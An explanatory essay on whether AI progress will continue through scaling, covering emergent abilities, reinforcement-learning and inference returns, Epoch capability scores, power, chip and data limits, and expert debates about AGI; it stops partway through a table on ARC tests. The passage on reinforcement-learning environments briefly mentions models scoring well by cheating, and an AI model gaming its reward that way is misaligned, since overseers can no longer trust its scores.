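Researchers dispute whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), collected tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. For example, a test might count a five-token answer only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises from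 50% to 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Much of the jump disappears when the test gives partial credit.

However, partial credit is of little use to someone who needs the right answer. A program that is 80% correct may not run, so the jump in usefulness is real even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Scoring also doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother measures.

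Loss can also fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many small skills, roughly in order of how often they are useful. Each skill may appear abruptly, while the loss averaged over all of them declines smoothly. If they are right, an investor can be confident that the next model will have a lower loss without knowing which new abilities it will have or whether anyone will pay for them.

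### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning doesn't yet have a formula as well tested as Chinchilla's. The most thorough public attempt is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Most of their experiments trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, gave the model 16 attempts at each, and fitted an S-shaped curve to its pass rate:

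R = R₀ + (K − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ˢ)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate and K is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. The best recipe had an s of about 2, which means a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from a tenth of its eventual gain to nine-tenths. Further compute then adds little, because the pass rate is close to its ceiling.

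The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one early version, computing the final step at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers and using larger batches of problems also raised it. Many other popular techniques mainly changed how fast the model reached its ceiling. A recipe that looks better in a small experiment can therefore do worse in a large one.

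The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to correctly forecast the next 50,000. Three repeat runs put the uncertainty in the ceiling at about two percentage points. But doubling a run is a short extrapolation compared with what OpenAI claimed for GPT-4. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, though results on a separate mathematics competition improved steadily too. The study doesn't show how reinforcement learning scales for an agent that spends days on a project with no clear right answer.

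Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) gives a much bleaker estimate, based mainly on charts published by OpenAI. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score of OpenAI's o1 model from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that if a given gain takes a 100-fold increase in inference compute, the same gain takes the square of that increase, 10,000-fold, in reinforcement-learning compute.

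Developers accepted such poor returns because they initially spent very little on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord expected other developers to follow soon and thought another jump or two was possible before further gains became expensive.

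Ord also estimated that an improvement as large as one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five data centres of the same size. The millionfold figure is much less certain than the comparison with inference, because Ord got it by multiplying a rule about inference, taken from studies of board games and other systems, by the ratio he read off OpenAI's charts. He calls the result an educated guess.

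The estimate also doesn't account for improvements in the underlying model. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and had a much higher ceiling. Discussing a new OpenAI pretraining run codenamed Spud, Greg Brockman told an interviewer that better pretraining "makes all the other steps much easier" because the model makes fewer mistakes as it practises (reported by R&D World). *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model at the time, credits "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A developer that reaches one model's ceiling can train a better model and start again, but that requires another expensive pretraining run.

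### Paying for longer reasoning

Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in inference compute often raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20% to about 80%. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, at least in the middle of the range. A question that costs $1 to answer at the lower score would cost $100 at the higher one.

A company can spread the one-off cost of training over more sales, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. Ord estimates that most of the improvement in early reasoning models came from using about 30 times as many tokens. He also thinks extra inference gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, so developers may be "losing the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

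The strongest reply, made in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, is that a $100,000 query might be a bargain if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The paper expresses uncertainty about whether such thresholds are common. They probably aren't for most everyday questions, since few people would pay a hundred times more for a slightly better holiday itinerary.

Prices are also falling fast. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched September's GPT-6 Astra on the company's index at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both new models do better on demanding tasks while producing fewer output tokens. On a benchmark that follows Ord's rule, a customer could gain about 25 percentage points by spending a cost saving like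 Sol's on longer reasoning.

That weakens Ord's argument about recurring costs more than his argument about returns. The same ability became much cheaper in under three months, so a capability that is too expensive to sell today may not remain so. But improving on that ability through longer reasoning alone still takes several times more compute for each similar gain. Prices also may not reflect computing costs, since a developer short of customers may sell below cost.

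### The slowdown of 2024 and what followed

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

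The best single test of those reports is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on dozens of benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table uses Epoch AI's scores up to June 2026. The last score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also published by Epoch.

| Model | Release | Score | Reasoning model? |
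|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | No |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | Yes |

The reports were at least partly right about pretraining. GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, which was two months older. It did beat the latest version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous main model without extended reasoning, by about eight points, so pretraining had not stopped working. Anyone who concluded that AI progress as a whole was ending was wrong. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 a year for models without extended reasoning. (That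 slower series ends with GPT-4.5, because developers moved their best work to reasoning models.)

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 reasoning model on the same base as its V3 model, released a month earlier, which makes the two unusually easy to compare. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a difference of more than a year's progress at the slower rate. Khatri and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. R1 also writes much longer answers, so part of its gain came from using more compute at inference.

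Even so, reasoning models may not explain all of the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and roughly links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the first reasoning models came out five months later. Either the estimated date is a little early or something else, such as better data, had already begun to help.

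OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute on each answer, give a rough idea of how much extra inference improves frontier models. GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points above GPT-5.5, and the Pro versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gained about two points each, though the margins of error overlap. At the current pace, frontier models improve by that much in six weeks to three months.

There was no sign of a general slowdown by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 was in line with the recent trend. Its lead was uneven, with 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's separate index. But these indices track ability over time, not how it changes with compute, which is what the premise concerns. Steady progress through 2026 is consistent with Ord's view that each step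 costs far more than the last, as long as developers can keep paying. Even if more compute continues to improve models, limits on data, chips and power could stop developers from scaling further.

### Are scaling laws really laws?

In an October 2025 talk quoted by R&D World, Gary Marcus said that "Sam Altman talks about scaling laws like they're a property of the universe." Marcus argued that they are observations, like Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), "and Moore's Law ran out". He had made the same case in 2022. He cited two recent models as evidence that the trend was already fading, saying that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" and that GPT-5 was "just okay".

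Marcus is right that the scaling laws are empirical regularities, not laws of nature. Theorists have offered explanations for them, but the exponents still come from experiments, and nobody can derive how far the laws will hold. That alone is a weak reason to expect them to fail soon. Moore's Law was never a law of nature either, yet people relied on it for about half a century, and anyone who predicted its early failure for that reason was wrong. The scaling laws have held over seven orders of magnitude, which is decent evidence that they will hold over the next one, but weaker evidence that they will hold over the next four.

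Moore's Law also differs from a scaling law in that it predicted what would happen over time, so it could fail when engineers ran out of affordable improvements. A scaling law predicts about how much the loss will fall if a developer multiplies the compute by a given factor, so it could remain true long after nobody can afford the next increase.

His two examples are weak tests. Llama 4 Maverick was a disappointment, scoring 133 on Epoch's index in April 2025, when the best models were above 144. But rivals were still improving, which suggests that Meta had fallen behind rather than that the methods had stopped working. GPT-5 scored three points above o3, its four-month-old predecessor, a gain slightly below the trend and well within the margin of error. It was a letdown mainly because Altman had led people to expect more. It also didn't test greater scale, since Epoch estimated in September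 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Marcus's other objection is that scaling won't fix the core problems of language models. This is harder to dismiss, because a lower average error doesn't guarantee that a particular weakness has been fixed. R&D World reports that Sutton has come to agree with Marcus about the limits of these models. The dispute over those limits is about whether another kind of system is needed, and a person can share Sutton's view and still think compute matters most.

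The slowdown Marcus predicted may yet arrive, but outsiders would have trouble recognising it because the leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use. OpenAI even left the absolute amounts off the charts that introduced o1. Outsiders can plot GPT-6 Astra's score against its release date, but not against the compute that produced it.

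## Can the inputs keep growing?

The second premise is that developers won't run short of electricity, chips, data or money before the gains arrive. It could fail even if returns to compute hold. Better algorithms also count as an input, since halving the compute needed for a result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

The most detailed forecast of these limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year. Epoch estimated how much of each input one developer could use in a single training run by 2030, and how large a run that would allow. It counted chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

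| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency, the delay as signals pass through a model's layers and between chips, limits how many training steps fit into a few months, but it looks unlikely to matter this decade. Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, was probably feasible by 2030. Epoch expected power to run short first and chips second.

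### Fourfold growth to 2030

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute grows fourfold each year for five years, it will increase by a factor of 1,024, to about 5 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030. That is two and a half times the level Epoch called feasible. It is within the forecast's ranges for chips, data and linked sites, but no single campus in the forecast could power it.

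Epoch based its estimate of the power needed for larger training runs on Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on a cluster needing 27 megawatts (MW). It expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of training by a factor of 24. A run 12,800 times the size of Llama's would then draw about 14 gigawatts (GW).

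This figure depends heavily on the growth rate. Threefold growth gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations and about 3 GW. Fivefold growth, the average since 2020 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), gives 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations and about 44 GW, at the top of the 2024 range.

Developers no longer publish their training compute, but satellite images show their data centers. The largest known site by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, the largest run in November 2026 would use about 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Under the same assumptions, it could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, somewhat below the 1.6 × 10²⁸ that the trend implies for that date. Known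 construction therefore roughly supports fourfold annual growth until early 2028, if a developer uses a whole site for one run. Epoch's list of planned sites hardly extends beyond that.

### Electric power

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first at 1,037 MW. The city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and it would pass 14 GW around the start of 2030 if it kept doubling at that pace. In 2024 Epoch had expected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so the first campus of that size came about four years early.

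Efficiency has also improved faster than forecast, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, rather than the 28% assumed in 2024. If that rate lasted until 2030, the training run projected to need 14 GW would need only about 8 GW, which was Epoch's central estimate of how much power the best-supplied American developer could obtain.

Power is cheap compared with chips. Epoch calculated that supplying it would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, even if developers had to pay for new power stations. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but expanding the grid takes longer. A transmission line typically takes about ten years, new power plants were waiting an average of five years for a connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so it may be finished long before the grid can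 serve it.

Connecting data centres to the grid has become a political issue in Texas. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited every project's power, water, finances and ownership. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that the grid operator then postponed its study of how much power the first batch of projects could have. More than 1,800 projects were waiting and had requested a total of 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand, set that July, was 91 GW, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

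Those requests can't all be serious. The United States generated an average of 477 GW in 2023, so the Texas queue alone would take nearly the entire country's output. A queue like this exaggerates future demand and delays real projects by mixing them with speculative ones.

The pause also has large gaps. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause may not apply to about 50 counties outside the main grid, or to sites that generate all their own electricity. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that the state's agriculture commissioner called it "all hat and no cattle". By mid-August, policy watchers were asking whether the audit would curb growth at all (Cobler, *Data center audit lacks specifics*, 2026).

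Local opposition could matter more than any single order. New York imposed a year-long halt in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, and residents of drought-stricken places such as Corpus Christi worry about how much water cooling systems use. Only 28 of 377 data-centre companies had answered a Texas survey about their power and water use, which probably added to their concern. Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by running gas turbines on site, but this brings noise and exhaust closer to neighbours. Opponents probably can't stop construction nationwide, but delaying a few large sites by a year would be enough to break a trend of doubling every ten months.

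### Chips and memory

Buyers worldwide had acquired AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023, so spending must have risen by a factor of about 1.7 a year, which accounts for more than half of the growth.

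In 2024 Epoch AI expected production to be limited most by advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Memory has become the more visible problem. By May 2026 it made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*. Manufacturers had expanded high-bandwidth memory largely by converting capacity for ordinary memory, and the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, expects shortages to worsen through 2027 and ease when new factories open in 2028. He is a blogger who observes the market from outside, but the date is plausible given how long chip factories take to build.

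Serving customers and training models compete for the same chips. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, though Epoch warns that its demand figures are rough. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. Efficiency gains have helped since. In November, Epoch's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power had grown only 2.6-fold.

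Even so, factories may be able to make more chips than the 2030 projection needs. If chip sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, spending then stops growing, and chips keep improving at the recent rate, the world would have about 280 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2029. By Epoch's ratio, the 5 × 10²⁹ run needs about 50 million of these and the 2 × 10²⁹ run about 20 million. A developer with OpenAI's 2025 share of the world's compute, 10% to 15%, would have too few for the larger run but could manage the smaller one by using half to three-quarters of its chips. On these assumptions, Epoch's forecast holds even if spending doesn't grow after 2026.

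### Training data

Text is the only input that nobody can produce faster by building more factories. Researchers estimate how much exists by multiplying the number of pages in search indexes by the average amount of text per page, then adjusting for duplicates. In 2024, Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion.

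Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, so 30 times the text supports about 900 times the compute. That allows a run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ operations. The projected run of 5 × 10²⁹ would need about 1,300 trillion tokens, more than twice the indexed web. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust the public stock of human text between 2026 and 2032.

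Developers can extend the supply of training data by training on the same text several times, or by adding images and video. Epoch guessed that an efficient model could represent an image, or a second of video, in about 22 tokens, which would add some 400 trillion tokens. Its estimates of how much training compute the data could support still span a factor of more than 3,000, so the forecast barely narrows down when data will limit scaling.

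Developers can use more compute to make up for the data shortage by having models write synthetic training data. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, a test can reject the bad ones, and the next model can train on the rest. Epoch estimated that generating such data would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. At the fourfold growth rate, that would set developers back only about half a year. The risk is that mistakes accumulate when models learn from other models' output, and an imperfect checker lets some of them through however much compute the developer uses.

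Instead of more text, reinforcement learning requires environments, meaning sets of tasks with a way to score attempts. The model can practise in each one many times, but someone must build them and stop the model from scoring well by cheating. *Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that this training mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has, in which case it can't replace the missing text.

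### Better algorithms

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Other estimates run to 16-fold or more. Over five years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 243-fold and a 16-fold gain to about a million-fold, so a forecast that uses the wrong rate could be off by a factor of roughly 4,000.

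Much of the gap arises because the estimates hold different things fixed. Ho's team measured how well models predict text, which mostly captures improvements in pretraining. The higher estimates usually compare the training compute of two models with the same benchmark score. This comparison also counts gains from better data and reinforcement learning, and it makes models that use little compute in training but reason at length for every answer look more efficient than they are.

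Training small models on larger models' answers further inflates the higher estimates of efficiency gains. If a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then 10²⁴ to train a small one that learns from its answers and matches its scores, the small run looks like a hundredfold gain in efficiency. But it was possible only because the large model already existed. High estimates are therefore a fair guide to how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls, but a figure nearer threefold is the safer assumption for how quickly the frontier advances.

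Even the threefold rate may not be constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested major innovations in small models and found that these explained only a small part of the gain Ho's team had estimated. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, so some algorithmic progress would slow if the growth of compute slowed, unless AI systems themselves find better algorithms.

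### Slower from 2027?

In February 2026 Toby Ord said his predictions were about "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" (from *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*). He thought larger pretraining runs would still bring some gains, and that a batch of new compute would sustain progress in 2026. Longer reasoning could also keep raising scores on tests where its cost isn't counted. But he expected reinforcement learning to help mainly where answers can be checked.

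Training runs seem likely to stop getting longer around 2027. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs beyond about nine months aren't worthwhile because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. If that trend continues, developers will reach the nine-month limit around then. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

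*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes the best reply to Ord. It argues that even if investment stops growing as a share of the economy, algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold, so effective compute still grows about 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. That is a good answer to predictions that progress will stop, but it concedes a lot to Ord. Effective compute now grows about 15-fold a year, from fivefold growth in training compute and threefold better algorithms, and on the logarithmic scale that matters for scaling laws, 4.2-fold growth is only about half as fast. If Epoch's capabilities index moves in step with effective compute on that scale, its annual gain would drop from 14 points to about 7.

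*Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown a little later, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. That would fit flat spending with only hardware improving, since compute would then grow 1.5-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is between a quarter and a third as fast as four- or fivefold growth. The slowdown would be gradual, because in the chip example above the world's stock still nearly doubles in the first year of flat spending.

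OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch's May 2026 analysis. Together they used perhaps 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of around a trillion dollars. Epoch thinks that is possible only if AI is by then dramatically speeding up economic growth.

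## Are today's methods enough, or nearly enough, for AGI?

The third premise is that present methods are nearly enough for AGI. If it is wrong, developers could keep buying compute and still be building a kind of system that never becomes AGI. People usually argue about this premise as a question of "scaling", a word that covers three different claims.

The boldest claim is that larger language models alone are enough for AGI. Hardly anyone at a frontier developer defends this now that the developers' best systems all rely on reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well.

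A more common claim is that a language model combined with reinforcement learning, tools such as a web browser, and some form of memory is enough. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Greg Brockman's bet on a single architecture and Alexandr Wang's remark that only know-how and "plumbing" remain reflect the same view. Dario Amodei's "big blob of compute" idea also fits, because his 2017 note allowed for any training objective that keeps working at scale.

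The most cautious claim is that AGI requires one or two more discoveries and that today's leading labs will make them. Demis Hassabis took roughly this position in December 2025, when he said developers should push scaling as far as possible but would probably need another breakthrough or two.

Ilya Sutskever agrees that a discovery is missing, but he left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to look for it. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to him that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had ever raised (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025). Sutskever replied that large companies spread their compute over many products, and that testing an idea takes much less compute than building the best system. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, ran on two chips, and no experiment in the original transformer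 paper used more than 64. But the transformer came from Google, and the companies that gained most from it were the ones that could afford to build larger versions. The leading labs may still profit from an outsider's discovery if they learn how it works, but Sutskever wouldn't describe his ideas on the podcast.

### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, this denies only the boldest claim, that scaling LLMs is enough by itself, but his reasons go further.

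Language models learn from what people write, and people rarely write down what every reader already knows, such as what happens to a full cup when someone pulls the tablecloth. Video contains more of this knowledge, but LeCun thinks that predicting it pixel by pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, like the movement of each leaf on a tree. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), first compresses video into an abstract description and then predicts how that description will change. The resulting world model lets a system simulate an action before taking it. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before, according to Transformer, but this is still far from general competence.

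Driving is the usual example of what today's methods lack. Transformer's writer needed 50 supervised hours to get a Florida licence, while Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison slightly overstates the human advantage, because a teenage learner has already had about 16 years of practice at seeing. It is also a poor argument against language models in particular, because Waymo's system isn't a language model. If neural networks of every kind need far more experience than people do, LeCun has to show that the ones he proposes will need less.

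LeCun could also be right about the physical world without ruling out AGI on every definition, since Amodei's doesn't require a body. LeCun's supporters answer that office work also needs a model of cause and effect, because someone told to enter a new market has to break that goal into steps and predict their effects. That is a fair reply, but it makes the objection easier to test, and language-model agents have been getting better at long tasks without JEPA. Google DeepMind has also been working on world models since at least the start of 2025. If AGI turns out to need them, the most cautious of the three claims could still be true.

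### Learning on the job

Rich Sutton argues, in conversation with Patel (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025), that a model trained on text learns to predict what a person would say, not what the world will do in response. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In his view, a language model in conversation has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say and nothing that could correct it.

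Patel answered that reinforcement learning supplies the goal. Models had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training that rewarded correct solutions. Sutton said mathematics was different because a system can compute the consequences of an assumption, but has to discover the consequences of an action in the world. After this concession, his objection still applies to business, medicine and engineering, but no longer to language models in general.

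Sutton's more durable point is that after models are trained and deployed, "their weights never change", as he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the start-up the two men founded. (Weights are a model's parameters.) Such a system can keep what it learns in its context, the text it is processing at that moment, or in notes that it rereads later, but its underlying skills stay the same. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, made the same complaint to Patel in October 2025, saying that you can't just tell these systems something and expect them to remember it. Nick Bostrom compares them to a brilliant new recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as The Week reports.

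Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because when a network learns something new, the changes to its weights can damage what it learned before. Sutton says this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, is "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm's main published tests appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They used networks far smaller than a frontier model and were about a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new.

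Sutton and Javed think notes and better training data won't be enough because of their "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind or simulator that every model of it is a rough approximation, so an agent has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. Someone could generate practice data for it, but only after human experts had worked out what good data looked like.

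Patel accepts that language models lack on-the-job learning but doubts that adding it requires starting again. A model that has absorbed the internet gets some answers right by luck or imitation, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he later compared human text to fossil fuel, which runs out but was not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors closer to Sutton's design.

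Sutton grants that nothing in principle prevents this. He argues from history that researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it and lose to those who rely on learning and computation. His interviewer at Sequoia cited AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games without human examples and outplayed predecessors that had used them. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games and could play itself millions of times. By Sutton's own hypothesis, nobody can simulate the real world that well, so AlphaZero supports his argument less than it seems to.

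### Practice without understanding

Sutskever complains that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asks Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are extreme versions of the first.

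He suspects that developers accidentally make this worse because they want new models to do well on published tests, and so build reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble those tests. If the resulting skill doesn't transfer well to other work, the scores will overstate how useful the model is. He describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, apologises, and then brings back the first while fixing the second.

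Sutskever accepts that people seem to learn sight and movement quickly only because evolution did most of the training. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning than today's models, and that a machine could have it too. He allows that neurons may do more computation than scientists think, which would make that method harder to copy.

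This is why he divides recent history into an "age of scaling", from about 2020 to 2025, and a return to an "age of research". He doubts that a hundred times more compute would transform everything, though he doesn't say that more compute has stopped helping.

Gary Marcus has made a related argument since the 1990s. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it failed to copy the final 1. The network had learned only the patterns in its examples, not the rule "repeat whatever you see", which a child would have grasped. Marcus concludes that AI needs components that handle explicit rules and symbols alongside neural networks. According to R&D World, he told the Royal Society that the mind "has parts" which work in different ways, and that language models copy only one of them.

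A modern model can copy odd numbers. Marcus's argument is hard to test today because developers keep their training data secret and the data covers an enormous range, so outsiders seldom know whether a problem lies inside or outside it. Without that knowledge, critics can explain a success as memorisation, and defenders can explain a failure as a gap in the data that the next model will fill.

### The survey of 2025

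Many academics share these doubts. In a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. TechSpot gives the 76% as a share of all 475, which is probably wrong because, according to AAAI (2025), respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robotics and other embodied AI. If the questions on AGI drew similar numbers, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

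The wording is also broader and vaguer than the headlines. "Current approaches" could mean language models alone or the whole toolkit. Someone who agrees with Hassabis that a breakthrough or two is missing would naturally answer "unlikely", so the result is not evidence against the most cautious claim. Another result challenges developers' view more. Of those who took the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, which would be much more than a modest addition. But they answered before models achieved gold-medal scores in mathematics by reasoning in ordinary language, and some would presumably answer differently now.

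### Three tests of learning something new

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough practice. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure how efficiently a system learns a skill it was not prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs three versions of it. They are the best available test of this dispute, because critics of scaling designed them and kept some of the tasks private.

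| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples | The same, with several interacting rules | Explore a small game without instructions, find the goal and reach it |
| Average person | 64% on the public evaluation set | About 60% | 48%, by OpenAI's estimate |
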